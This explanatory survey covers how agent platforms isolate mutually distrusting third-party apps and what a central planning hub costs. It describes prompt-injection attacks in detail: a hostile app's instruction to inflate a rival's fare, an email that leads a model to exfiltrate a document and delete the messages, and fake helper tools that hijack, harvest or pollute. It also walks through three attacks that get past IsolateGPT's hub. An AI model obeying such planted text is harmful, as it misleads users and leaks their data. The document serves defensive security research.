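# Isolating mutually distrusting applications in agent platforms, and what a central planning hub costs

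## Why applications that share one model can harm each other

An agent platform is a system in which a large language model carries out a user's request by calling installed applications, or apps. ChatGPT and Gemini both support apps from outside developers. Vendors call these apps plugins, tools, skills, connectors or extensions. The developers of two apps on the same platform have usually never dealt with each other and may be competitors, so neither has any reason to trust the other's work.

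Isolation means running each app in its own environment so that it cannot reach the others directly. A trusted part of the platform, the hub, receives the user's request, plans the work and carries messages between apps. This makes the system slower and more expensive to run, sometimes makes it less capable, and gives the hub a lot of power. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on how much damage apps can do without it.

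### How a platform answers a request

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) divides an app into three parts. In the description, the developer tells the model what the app does and when to use it. The schema fixes the shape of the app's inputs and outputs. The function, a script or a remote service, does the work. The platform loads the descriptions and schemas of the installed apps into the model's context window, the text the model processes when it produces a reply. The window also holds the conversation so far and whatever the platform has stored about the user.

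Suppose the user asks the platform to email a colleague the annual report from a cloud drive. The model reads the request alongside the app descriptions and plans to fetch the file through the drive app, then attach it through the email app. The planner is whatever decides which apps to call, in what order and with what data, even on platforms that have no separate component of that name. The platform makes the first call and adds the drive app's output to the context window as text. The model reads that output before choosing the next step, and repeats this until it marks the task complete, so any app's output can change the steps that follow.

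In a shared context, one model reads the descriptions and outputs of all apps together. This also makes agent platforms convenient, since nobody had to write code connecting that drive app to that email app.

Suppose a user has two ride apps installed, an honest one called MetroHail and a hostile one called QuickRide, and asks for the lower fare for a trip. The true fares are $18 with MetroHail and $22 with QuickRide, but QuickRide's developer has planted an instruction telling the model to add $10 to any fare MetroHail quotes. The model reports $28 for MetroHail and $22 for QuickRide, so the user books QuickRide, which is actually more expensive.

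Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) describe this example in *IsolateGPT*, their design for an isolated platform. They built both apps and tested the $10 version on VanillaGPT, an ordinary shared-context platform they wrote for comparison, with GPT-4 as the model. The model inflated MetroHail's fare. QuickRide could cause this without access to MetroHail's code or servers because the model that compared the fares also read QuickRide's text.

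The general name for this trick is indirect prompt injection. Someone places instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or an app's output, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to confusion over attribution. The user's and the attacker's commands arrive in the same context, and the model cannot reliably tell who issued which.

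They also describe a subtler failure that involves no instruction at all. A paper that praises itself may get a kinder review from a model, although the praise commands nothing. Their condition for being immune to this is simple to write down. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a user's query q, given untrusted data d that it has to read. Add to d some material δ that has no bearing on the right answer. The decision should stay the same:

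J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

QuickRide could break this condition by adding remarks to its quote that its rivals are unreliable. Comparing fares requires reading both quotes, so separating the apps does not by itself remove this problem.

### Four harms, two of them without an attacker

After the altered fare, the second of the four harms that Wu and colleagues describe is theft. They used the ready-made Gmail and Google Drive apps from LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents. Both apps were honest, but an outside attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for the model. On VanillaGPT, the model fetched a sensitive document from the drive, emailed it to the attacker, and then deleted both the incoming and outgoing messages. An attacker can therefore cause harm without having an app on the platform, as long as an honest app reads text the attacker wrote.

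The third harm can occur without a hostile party. The user books a doctor's appointment through an app named Health Companion and gives a name, an email address and a medical history that includes recent heart surgery. Later the same user asks for a flight from Irvine to Paris. The description of the travel app, Travel Mate, asks for any personal information already on record, without defining the term. The model interprets this literally and passes the user's heart surgery, hypertension and asthma to the travel app along with the name. It also books first class, though the user had asked for "the most advanced service" only for the doctor's appointment.

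In the fourth case, two apps interfere with each other although neither is malicious. The description of Creative Muse, a fiction-writing assistant, contains a strong instruction to treat every query as a prompt for a story. The description of Symptom Solver, a diagnosis app, contains an equally strong instruction to be factual. Each description is reasonable for an app running alone, but when the user reports fatigue and persistent pain, the model tries to follow both and returns a mixture of fantasy tale and medical advice.

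These demonstrations were staged on a model that is now several generations out of date, and they show that the mechanism works but not how often. To measure a success rate, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 scripted attacks against VanillaGPT, and 20.2% succeeded. They attribute many of the failed attacks to the model's guardrails, its trained tendency to refuse suspicious instructions. Newer models may well refuse more, but that helps mainly with the first two harms. The last two involve no suspicious instructions, because every instruction came from a developer acting in good faith.

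### What happens with real tools

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) reports the largest test of app-against-app attacks on real software. The numbers below are from this preprint; the published version appeared at the NDSS security symposium (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

This attack is less direct than QuickRide's. A hostile tool presents itself as a helper for a popular tool, offering, for example, to format its input or check its output for errors. Models tend to accept such offers. One news tool takes a stock ticker where a user would give a company name, and the model picked a hostile "name to ticker" helper even though it already knew the tickers. Getting the helper into the sequence of calls is called hijacking. The helper can then harvest data that the other tool handles, or pollute that tool's input or results. One demonstration tool posed as a validator of financial data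 and raised the stock prices in it by 10%. In another run, the ticker for Netflix became the one for Nike.

An automatic tester named Chord measures how many tools are vulnerable to this. For each target tool, Chord uses a language model to create two hostile companion tools, one meant to run just before the target and one just after. It then starts an agent from a clean state and gives it a task that calls for the target. Chord runs five rounds for each position, each with a different query. If the agent calls the companion in fewer than three rounds, Chord rewrites the companion's description and tries again. It tests harvesting and polluting in the same way, with five rounds each.

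Between October 2024 and March 2025, 281 tools were collected from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, a similar framework. Only 66 could be set up and run, after excluding those that needed paid accounts or complex environments such as an online shop. With GPT-4o as the model, Chord hijacked 50 of the 66, harvested data from 48 and polluted 45.

These counts treat a tool as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one round out of five, in either position. This low bar does not inflate the hijacking count much, because the attack on the median hijacked tool worked in all five rounds when the hostile tool went first, and in three or four when it went second. Polluting was less reliable, and worked in two or more rounds out of five on half of the polluted tools. The researchers supplied all the hostile tools themselves, so the study measures how exposed benign tools are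 once somebody has installed a hostile one. It does not measure how common hostile tools are.

Li, Liao and Cui also tested four existing defences on a sample of ten hijackable tools. Without a defence, the companion that ran first succeeded in 78% of attempts. With one, it succeeded in 60% to 77%, depending on the defence. When the companion ran second, some defences were no better than having none. Ten tools are too few to rank the defences, and the explanation for the weak results is more persuasive than the percentages. Prompt injection detectors look for instructions in a tool's output, but these companions returned only plausible data. The most effective defence in this test was a filter that drops tools a model classifies as unnecessary, but it sometimes dropped the honest tool as well.

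They also found that in both frameworks, a tool can fetch its description from its developer's server when it starts. The model may therefore read a different description from the one a reviewer approved before the app was published.

### Hostile apps in a real marketplace

Hostile developers published many malicious "skills" on ClawHub in 2026. ClawHub is the marketplace for skills, which are third-party extensions to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines (The Hacker News, 2026). In early February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. Their professional-looking documentation told users to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware. On macOS, it was Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency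 wallets. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown past 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

ClawHub then added automatic screening. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. (Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, so the two reports are not independent.) One of the five, which resembles the fare example, posed as an adviser comparing banks, brokerages and crypto exchanges. It required the agent, before answering any financial question, to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation.

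In an academic study, *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills, checked the suspicious ones by running them and by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious. That is just under 1%, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. The two figures can't be read as a trend, because the methods differ and ClawHub had removed many of the early malicious skills in between.

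*MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories, and only 12 of them (1.7%) target the agent itself by rewriting its goals, its identity or the priority of its instructions. Most of the rest are conventional malware packaged as skills. These samples show that hostile developers publish on open marketplaces and that some get past screening, but they are weak evidence that those developers sabotage other apps through a shared model. The best evidence for such sabotage is still experimental. Keeping apps out of each other's context also would not have stopped a user from installing Atomic Stealer by hand.

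### Whom to distrust

A threat model states what an attacker controls and what the defender may rely on. Li, Mallick and colleagues distinguish two for agent platforms. In the weak threat model, the defender can trust app descriptions and formats, so attacks can reach the platform only through what an app returns. In the strong threat model, the attacker also controls the descriptions and formats. The table describes both and adds Wu and colleagues' assumptions about outside content and the model.

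| Element | Who supplies it | Who relies on it | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App code | App developer | User | Possibly hostile, felt through its output | Possibly hostile |
| App description and format | App developer | Planner, when it chooses apps | Trusted | Possibly hostile |
| App output | App code or remote service | Planner, user, other apps | Possibly hostile | Possibly hostile |
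| Content the app reads (emails, web pages) | Anyone | The app, then everything downstream | Possibly hostile | Possibly hostile |
| Model | Platform operator or model vendor | Everyone | No ill intent, but open to deception | The same |
| Hub | Platform operator | User and all apps | Trusted | Trusted |
| User | – | Hub | Trusted as the source of the request | The same |

The apps cannot rely on each other's good faith in either model, so the table omits such trust. MetroHail has to trust the hub to report its fare correctly, and the hub has to trust that the request came from the user.

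In the ride example, the two models differ in when QuickRide can plant an instruction. Under the weak model, it can do so only in its reply, after the platform has called it. Under the strong model, it can put the instruction in its description, which the planner reads before calling anything. The instruction could then make the planner leave MetroHail out of the plan, and the user would never learn that there was a second quote.

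IsolateGPT describes apps as untrustworthy, but it belongs with the weak model because its hub plans from the app descriptions and assumes that somebody has vetted them. Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrated attacks on that hub through both descriptions and outputs. Most security work on agents also assumes trusted tools, as Qu and colleagues point out, but that assumption no longer holds in open marketplaces. The weak model seems defensible for a company that writes or reviews every app it installs and controls every update. For a marketplace like ClawHub, where descriptions can change after review, the strong model is the right one to plan for.

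Both threat models cover what one app can do to the others and to the platform. Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks confined to a single app. If a malicious email takes over the email app, isolation aims to stop the damage from spreading to the cloud drive, but it does not protect the mailbox. Isolation also does not prevent QuickRide from quoting a false price for its own rides.

### An old idea in new conditions

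Computer scientists have worked on this problem for half a century. Michael Schroeder's 1972 MIT doctoral thesis, *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, dealt with programs that have to work together in one computation while each needs protection from the others. The problem arose again in web browsers when sites turned from documents into applications. Browsers first used the same-origin policy, which limits what a page from one site may read from another. When that proved inadequate, they moved to sandboxes and separate processes, most recently Chrome's Site Isolation. Traditional desktop systems ran every program with the user's full privileges. Mobile systems, and later desktop ones, separated apps from the system and from one another and gave them defined channels for communication. Wu and colleagues base their design on this earlier work and argue that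 agent platforms differ from these systems in two ways.

The first reason is that apps communicate with each other and with the platform in natural language. A conventional interface accepts, say, a date and two place names, and a few lines of code can reject anything else. A database query has a grammar, so software can find and neutralise a dangerous fragment. These checks don't work for natural language. "The fare is $22, and other quotes for this route are usually out of date" might be useful information or an attempt to mislead, and parsing the sentence can't establish which.

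The second is that apps on an agent platform need far more outside access. A phone app can do much of its work in a sandbox with little of it. A travel app on an agent platform is supposed to have the user's name, passport details and seating preference without asking, because the user gave them last week in another conversation. It may also need to detect that a calendar function exists so that it can request the user's free days. Complete isolation would make the app safe but not very useful. Its isolated environment therefore has to receive some personal data, and something has to decide how much. In the ride example, the apps need the user's location but should not receive information about the heart surgery.

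## Giving each application its own environment

An app can do harm through its code and through its text, which includes its description and whatever it returns. Ordinary sandboxing, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the machine, deals only with the code. If a builder moved QuickRide's code to a separate computer with no connection to MetroHail, the fare attack would work as before, because QuickRide's text would still enter the context window where the model compares the fares.

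*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such failures and sorts it by the boundary at which isolation first breaks. The five boundaries are between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. A hostile description breaks the boundary between agent and tool as soon as the model reads it, since it can change which app the model picks before any app has run. A code sandbox works at the boundary between agent and execution, where a decision turns into an action, so the model may already have made the wrong decision by then.

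### Six things to separate

Code, files, credentials and network access are familiar from any operating system, while memory and model context are specific to platforms built on language models.

A process is a running program with its own working memory. If two apps run in one process, QuickRide's code can find MetroHail's fare in that memory and overwrite it before any model reads it. Giving each app its own process prevents this, but if the apps share a disk, a hostile app can still replace a helper program that other apps rely on, and the platform then runs the attacker's version. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in agents that let installed skills choose their own tools for handling files or browsing the web.

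Credentials are the passwords and access tokens the platform uses to log in to the user's accounts. If they are stored in settings that every app can read, QuickRide can take the drive app's token and download the user's files. This involves no model, and the platform shows no confirmation prompt, because the request never passes through the platform.

An app with unrestricted network access can send the data it obtains to any server. A list of permitted addresses limits this, but the app still has to reach its own developer's server, and a malicious developer can collect the data there. Such a list would not have stopped the theft that Wu and colleagues demonstrated, because the stolen document left through the Gmail app, which has to be able to send email.

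Shared memory, the platform's stored record of past conversations, exposed the user's heart surgery to the travel app. It also lets an attack last longer. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw-type agents keep their memory in text files and condense it when the context window fills up, so a tool's false or malicious output may end up in the long-term record and influence later tasks. On a platform with shared memory, an app could keep affecting the others after the user removes it.

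If applications share a model context, the fare can still be altered even when everything else is separate. The hijacking in *Les Dissonances*, where hostile tools posed as helpers for popular ones, would also still work, because it relied on one model reading the descriptions of both tools. Separating only the contexts achieves little if QuickRide's code can read MetroHail's data from the disk.

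### The spoke in IsolateGPT

In IsolateGPT, Wu and colleagues separate both code and text. Each app runs in its own spoke, an isolated environment that also contains a model instance, a memory and an operator. The operator is ordinary software that follows a fixed sequence of steps and contains no language model.

Suppose the user asks for a ride with MetroHail. The hub starts MetroHail's spoke, or reuses an existing one, and with the user's permission passes it the request and the data it needs, such as the pick-up address. The operator gives these to the spoke's model, along with relevant entries from the spoke's own memory. The model writes a plan and carries it out by calling MetroHail's functions. If the plan needs data that the spoke lacks, the operator requests it from the hub. The hub either shows the user the stored data and asks whether to share it, or asks the user to supply it.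 Finally, the operator returns the result to the hub, which displays it.

Wu and colleagues kept language models out of the operator because it constantly handles untrusted text. Software that checks a message's format and forwards it cannot follow an instruction hidden in the message. It also cannot recognise one, so the hidden instruction reaches whichever model reads the message next.

IsolateGPT runs all this inside a process sandbox like Chrome's, with the hub and each spoke as separate processes. It uses a Linux facility called seccomp to limit each spoke to the few system calls (requests to the operating system) it needs, such as those for exiting and for reading or writing particular files. Another facility, setrlimit, caps the processor time and memory a spoke may use and the size of the files it may create, so that one app cannot bring down the rest by exhausting the machine's resources.

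The network rule confines an app to its root domain, the part of a web address that a developer registers. MetroHail's app could contact only addresses under metrohail.com, and it would still need the user's permission to send data there. But a cloud provider may serve thousands of customers from one root domain, and an app confined to that domain could still send data to an attacker's account there.

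Wu and colleagues ran their evaluation on GPT-4, which OpenAI hosts on its own servers, so each app's "own model instance" was a separate conversation with the same remote model, not a separate copy on separate hardware. This keeps QuickRide's instructions out of the context in which a model handles MetroHail, as long as the platform never mixes the two and the provider keeps separate requests apart. The design also lets an app use a different model from the others, such as one its developer has tuned for the task.

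The spoke's memory holds the user's exchanges with that one app, plus any data the hub has shared with it. Travel Mate's spoke would therefore hold nothing about heart surgery unless the hub sent it. The hub, however, logs all messages between the user and every spoke, and a model condenses this log into summaries that the hub's planner reads when it interprets the next request. The log includes apps' replies, so text from apps in separate spokes can still end up together in the hub, although it is better guarded there than it would be without isolation.

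When the hub in IsolateGPT finds that two apps don't depend on each other, as in the fare comparison, it forbids any contact between them and combines their results in a "vanilla" spoke. This spoke has a model, a memory and an operator but no app. An instruction about MetroHail's fare in QuickRide's description never reaches the spoke's model. If QuickRide puts a misleading remark in its quote, the model reads the remark next to MetroHail's quote and might still pick the wrong ride, but it can reach an app only through the hub.

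Vanilla spokes also handle requests that need no app, and Wu and colleagues suggest giving some of them specialised models, such as one for medical questions. Another option is for the hub to start a spoke without any earlier context, as in private browsing. For a traveller who wants to keep last week's doctor's appointment out of a flight booking, this would be cruder but more dependable than relying on a model to judge what counts as personal information.

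### Containers and a privileged orchestrator

ACE, the design by Li and colleagues, runs each app in its own container. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, the network and the machine's users, though it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A privileged process called the orchestrator starts each app's container, called a worker, and gives it only the access that the app requires. For example, an app that loads documents gets access to files, which most apps don't get. Developers declare what their apps require, so a hostile developer could ask for too much. ACE partly counters this by preferring apps with fewer privileges when it makes its concrete plan.

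Workers exchange data only with the orchestrator, not with each other. The orchestrator checks inputs against the app's schema and outputs against the declared types, and it shuts down any worker that runs past its time limit.

ACE also isolates the plan. A model writes the plan as a short program, and a separate plan worker runs it in a container with no access to files. The plan worker cannot call an app itself, so it sends a request to the orchestrator and waits for the answer. Li and colleagues worry more here about bad code than malice, since a faulty model-written program might accidentally overwrite a system file.

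The more important difference is that an IsolateGPT spoke contains a model that reads what its app returns, while an ACE worker needs no model. The platform passes the app's output on as a number or a string and never places it in a model's context window. No model will therefore read any instructions QuickRide puts in its reply, but this also means that no model can interpret the reply.

### How strong the walls are

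Besides processes and containers, platforms can isolate code with WebAssembly, virtual machines or trusted hardware. WebAssembly is a compact program format that runs inside a supervising program, the runtime, and can reach only the functions the runtime provides. IronClaw, a security-focused agent similar to OpenClaw, uses it for some of its tools. Each virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among several of them. Trusted hardware adds protection against the machine's own operating system. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) uses it for agents that run on phones and similar devices.

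The table lists these options roughly in order of isolation strength, though a well-built WebAssembly runtime can be stronger than a badly configured container. The start-up overheads are a general ordering, not measurements.

| Boundary | What enforces it | Start-up cost | What can still escape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with system-call limits | Shared kernel | Very low | Attacks on kernel flaws, misuse of permitted calls, side channels | IsolateGPT |
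| WebAssembly | Runtime | Very low once the runtime is running | Attacks on runtime flaws, misuse of the functions it hands over, side channels | IronClaw |
| Container | Shared kernel, with separate views of files and network | Low | Attacks on kernel flaws or bad configuration, side channels | ACE |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor | Moderate to high | Attacks on hypervisor flaws, side channels; the host can read its memory | Comparison system in AgenTEE |
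| Virtual machine on trusted hardware | Processor and firmware | High, since it must also prove what software it runs | Physical attacks, attacks on firmware flaws, side channels | AgenTEE |

A side channel is an indirect trace of what a program is doing, such as how long an operation takes or how heavily the program uses a shared processor cache. One app can sometimes use these traces to infer what another is doing without reading its data. Li and colleagues exclude side channels and escapes from containers from ACE's guarantees, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude side channels in the processor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined app could use indirect clues to work out which other app it is dealing with, even though IsolateGPT hides the name.

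Isolation also has to cover the key-value cache, where the software that runs a language model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that an attacker who can read this cache may be able to reconstruct the model's confidential instructions, and that one who can alter it may be able to steer the model without changing the visible text. If several spokes share a model server, the server has to keep their caches separate.

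AgenTEE addresses distrust among more parties than IsolateGPT or ACE does. The suppliers of the model, the agent software and the apps distrust one another, and all of them distrust the operating system on the user's device. AgenTEE places the agent software, the model and the third-party apps in separate virtual machines, whose memory neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read. It relies on the Confidential Compute Architecture, an extension to Arm's processor designs. When a virtual machine starts, the firmware signs a record of the software inside. The owner of a secret, such as model weights or an access key, checks this record before sending the secret in. This check is called attestation. A firmware component of about 27,000 lines enforces the separation, so nobody has to trust the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines.

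The reported slowdown is small, at most 5.15% compared with ordinary processes. Abdollahi and colleagues measured how long an agent waited for its model to answer, testing two simple agents with two small models and taking the median of nine queries. With the chatbot and the smaller model, the wait rose from about 93 to 98 seconds. Processors with the Arm extension are not yet on sale, so the test ran on a prototype built on a cheap development board, and a modern phone should be much faster in absolute terms. The test involved only two virtual machines, one for the agent and one for the model. The result may not hold for a phone with a dozen apps, each in a virtual machine that has to boot and needs its own memory.

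AgenTEE does not separate the apps' text, because its agent software still gathers the apps' outputs and feeds them to one model. QuickRide could pass attestation with genuine software and still return a reply containing the instruction about MetroHail's fare.

### What current platforms isolate

ChatGPT and many open-source agents can connect to apps through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard in which a host runs the model and servers supply the tools. Under one of its design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look inside other servers. The host keeps the full history, gives each server only the information it needs, and controls any contact between servers. This principle covers only what servers receive, so a host can follow it fully and still load every server's descriptions and outputs into one context window, where QuickRide's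 instruction would work as it did on VanillaGPT.

ChatGPT apps can include widgets, interactive panels such as forms that appear inside the conversation. According to OpenAI's white paper on app security, widgets run in a sandbox that OpenAI controls and pass only narrowly defined interface state back to the model. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide tells developers to request as little access as possible, to use ChatGPT's confirmation prompts for destructive actions, and to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. This advice is sensible, but a hostile developer can ignore it. When Wu and colleagues described ChatGPT in 2024, its apps shared one model instance, and a sandbox for widgets would not by itself change that.

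In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues sorted the open-source agent OpenClaw and its relatives into four groups and examined the agent with the most GitHub stars in each. These were OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the minimalist Nanobot, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs an existing agent inside a sandbox. In all four, tools that run one after another share a single context. Their intermediate results stay in it, so one tool's output can change how the agent uses the next. By contrast, an operating system prevents ordinary programs in a chain from reading each other's memory and lets them exchange data only through explicit channels. The agents sometimes drop old material when they condense a long conversation, but they do this to save space and follow no security policy.

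The agents do have sandboxes for code. IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly, where they can reach only the workspace folder and a list of approved web addresses. This sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, not those it reaches through an MCP server, a common route for third-party apps. NemoClaw puts the entire agent in one sandbox, restricts its files and network traffic, and stores credentials where the agent cannot read them directly. This protects the user's computer from the agent but does little to protect MetroHail from QuickRide when both are inside the same sandbox.

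Some platforms leave the context shared and control the model's actions instead. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) puts a permission engine between the model and its tools. The engine allows each proposed call, refuses it or asks for confirmation, depending on the tool, its arguments and the current mode. In read-only mode, for example, it refuses any call that would change a file. This limits what a manipulated model can do, even if nobody notices the manipulation. But the fare attack needs no forbidden action, because the model misreports one price and then books a ride through an app the user has approved. Even if the engine asked for confirmation, the user would see a $22 ride that appears to be the cheaper one. The paper gives worked examples of the system but does not measure how well it stops attacks.

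Pirch and colleagues recommend a design closer to a spoke, in which each tool call would get a fresh context holding only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output. The agent could summarise or clean an output before passing it on and attach a label recording its origin. They consider this feasible, and IsolateGPT had already implemented a version of it in 2024, with one lasting context for each app rather than a fresh one for each call.

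## A hub that plans from application descriptions and outputs

Even with every app in its own spoke, some component has to detect that both MetroHail and QuickRide are installed, decide which to call, and combine their answers. In IsolateGPT, the hub does this, using a language model to plan. The model receives the description of every app and a record of earlier conversations, which includes text the apps returned.

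### From request to plan

The hub consists of an operator, a planner and a memory. The operator, like those in the spokes, is ordinary software that follows fixed steps, and it receives every request first. The planner then receives the request, along with context from earlier conversations and the list of apps with their descriptions. It first decides whether the request needs an app. If so, it names a primary app to handle the request and any secondary apps that might help. For the earlier request to email a colleague the annual report from a cloud drive, the email app is primary and the drive app secondary.

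The planner also works out whether the apps depend on each other. The email app needs the file from the drive app, so the hub will let them exchange messages, which it won't allow between the two ride apps. If several apps could serve as the primary one, the operator asks the user to pick, as a phone does when two browsers are installed. The operator then gets the data the chosen app needs from the hub's memory and starts that app's spoke.

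The model in the email spoke has no information about whether a drive app is installed, only that the platform supports functions of that kind. When it needs a file, it requests the function from the hub, which compares the request with its own plan. The plan lists the drive app as a helper, so the request matches. If the email app requested the user's smart lock instead, the permission dialog would warn the user that the request was unexpected. This check is one of IsolateGPT's main defences, and its value depends on the plan being sound.

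Besides the message log and its summaries, the hub's memory holds facts that a model extracts from the log, such as the user's name or home city. Wu and colleagues store the summaries and facts both for each spoke and for all conversations together, so the hub can detect, for example, that the travel app lacks an email address the user has already given to another app. When a new request arrives, the planner gets a limited number of recent messages and all the general summaries.

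### The case for letting the planner read this much

Descriptions of the installed apps help the planner write a plan that the platform can carry out. Without them, the planner might call for a function that no installed app provides, or overlook an app that the user installed for the task. The descriptions also let the platform use a new app immediately, without anyone writing rules for when to call it. If an app needs a function that no installed app provides, the hub can offer to install one that does.

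The planner needs the history to handle requests that refer back to earlier ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who books a trip through a travel app and then asks the platform to cancel the meetings that clash with it. The second request doesn't contain the dates, and if the travel app chose the flight, they may appear only in its reply.

IsolateGPT can also adapt while it works on a request, because the model in a spoke reads each reply before taking the next step. On a benchmark of 21 queries that require apps to work together, IsolateGPT took the expected steps in 76% of cases but gave the right final answer in 95%. It sometimes called an app again after failing to parse its reply, or skipped an app and did the work itself. VanillaGPT, the comparison system without isolation, had the same scores, so isolation had not removed this flexibility. A fixed program would have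 had more trouble with an unreadable reply, unless its author had foreseen the problem.

The security argument rests on the hub making its plan in a protected process, before any app starts work on the request. Wu and colleagues consider all of the planner's inputs clean at that point because the request comes from the user, the app descriptions were reviewed before publication, and the data in memory was, by their account, also vetted. They conclude that the hub's judgement is hard to manipulate and "reasonably reliable". The assumption about memory is the weakest, since the hub builds its memory from a log that includes the apps' replies.

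### Two attacks through an app's output

Li and colleagues, who designed ACE, attacked IsolateGPT with the same pair of ride apps, and QuickRide is again the hostile one.

They describe the hub differently than its designers do. In their account, the planner writes a detailed plan, but the hub keeps only the plan's list of apps. A second component, which they call the execution manager, has its own language model that picks an app from the list, reads the reply, and chooses the next step until it judges the request complete.

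In the first attack, the plan is to call QuickRide and then MetroHail. QuickRide's reply contains a claim that fare apps in general have been compromised and serve illegal purposes. The execution manager's model reads this and stops before calling MetroHail. The user sees a vague message about a technical issue and gets no fare, although MetroHail was working and did not depend on QuickRide. Li and colleagues argue that the platform should have shown MetroHail's fare and reported that QuickRide had failed. The attack breaks the assumption that a model can read an app's output while deciding what to run next without the output influencing that decision.

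A competitor would gain little from this attack, because the user doesn't see QuickRide's fare either. It would help someone who wanted to make the platform look unreliable. The error message is too vague to show the cause, so the user has no reason to remove QuickRide and may well get the same error the next day.

The second attack reverses the order. MetroHail returns its true fare, and then QuickRide returns an instruction to report a normal fare for itself and an inflated one for MetroHail. The model in QuickRide's spoke repeats the instruction word for word, and the execution manager's model follows it. The user sees two plausible fares and no error message, just as on VanillaGPT.

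IsolateGPT's protection relied on the assumption that an instruction could take effect only in the spoke where it arrived. Wu and colleagues had tested the fare attack on their own system, and neither fare changed. They explained that the model in QuickRide's spoke can carry out QuickRide's instructions only inside that spoke, where there is no MetroHail fare to alter. Li and colleagues got around this by having the spoke's model pass the instruction on instead of carrying it out.

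Both attacks work in the weak threat model, where only outputs may be hostile. They are also the kind of attack IsolateGPT was meant to prevent, since Wu and colleagues promised to stop an attack on one app from spreading to others and listed influencing how other apps run among the attacker's goals. The evidence is limited because Li and colleagues give only one example of each attack and no success rate against IsolateGPT. Results can vary from run to run, and Wu and colleagues warn anyone repeating their tests that attacks on either system sometimes fail for this reason. The examples still show that the attacks are possible, which is enough to refute a claim that the design rules them out.

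### Which model reads the outputs?

Both attacks depend on a language model in the hub that reads the results of independent apps. Li and colleagues place the model there, but IsolateGPT's designers, Wu and colleagues, write that the hub's operator contains no language model. In their account, a vanilla spoke, which has a model but no app, combines these results.

The code that the designers released under IsolateGPT's earlier name, SecGPT, fits their account better. Its file listing appears in *SecGPT (aka IsolateGPT)* (2024), an entry in ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The hub's folder contains one file each for the hub, its operator and its planner. The vanilla spoke's file is in the spoke folder, and no file is named after an execution manager.

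The designers also worked with LlamaIndex on a version for its framework. When the hub in LlamaIndex's *Secgpt* starts, it gives a language model to the planner but not to the operator. For each request, it calls the planner once, hands the plan to the operator, and returns the operator's output. The hub code has no loop in which the hub's model reads one app's reply and then picks the next app. Such a loop could exist elsewhere, because the operator can pass the work to a spoke, and every spoke has a model.

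The vanilla spoke probably explains most of the disagreement. When the user compares fares, it acts as the primary spoke. Its model requests help from the ride apps through the hub, reads both replies and writes the answer. Li and colleagues give a similar job to the execution manager. If this is the model they attacked, they put it in the wrong part of the platform, but their attacks need little change. A reply from QuickRide could still cause the model to stop before it has MetroHail's fare, or to misreport that fare.

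The model's location does affect how much damage a successful attack can do. If a model in the hub chose the next app, an attacker who controlled that model could call any app on the approved list. A model in a vanilla spoke has to send its requests to the operator, which checks them against the plan and asks the user for permission unless the user has already given it. An instruction from QuickRide could therefore ruin the comparison, but it should not fetch the user's documents unless something else also fails.

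The accounts also differ on what happens to a reply before a model reads it. Li and colleagues write that the execution manager's model receives raw output without prior verification. Wu and colleagues describe a protocol in which apps must declare the format of their replies, and the operators drop any message that doesn't match. If QuickRide had declared its fare as a number, a reply containing sentences would never have reached the other model. Many apps have to return free text, though, and for those IsolateGPT relies on the user to spot a hostile message. Wu and colleagues claim that malicious apps cannot alter results in the vanilla spoke. That seems too strong for apps that return text, because the spoke's model has to read the text to combine it.

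### An attack through a description

The third attack needs only QuickRide's description, not hostile output. The description says that QuickRide calculates fares, and it also contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out of any plan for a fare request. The planner reads both apps' descriptions and lists only QuickRide. The user receives one fare, with no sign that the platform ignored another app that could have answered. This attack doesn't depend on the dispute about the execution manager, because both papers agree that the planner reads the descriptions. In LlamaIndex's version, the hub passes the planner the tool information with every request.

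The other safeguards in IsolateGPT don't help, because they run after the plan is made. The operator prompts the user to choose between apps only if the planner has listed more than one. The check for unexpected requests compares them with the manipulated plan, so if a spoke later requested MetroHail, the hub would be more likely to warn about MetroHail than about QuickRide.

The attack violates the assumption that somebody has vetted the descriptions. Wu and colleagues state this assumption, so the attack shows what happens without vetting but does not contradict their claims. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare defences. They credit IsolateGPT with protecting the plan in the weak threat model but not in the strong one, and they find that it protects neither the correctness nor the availability of execution in either model.

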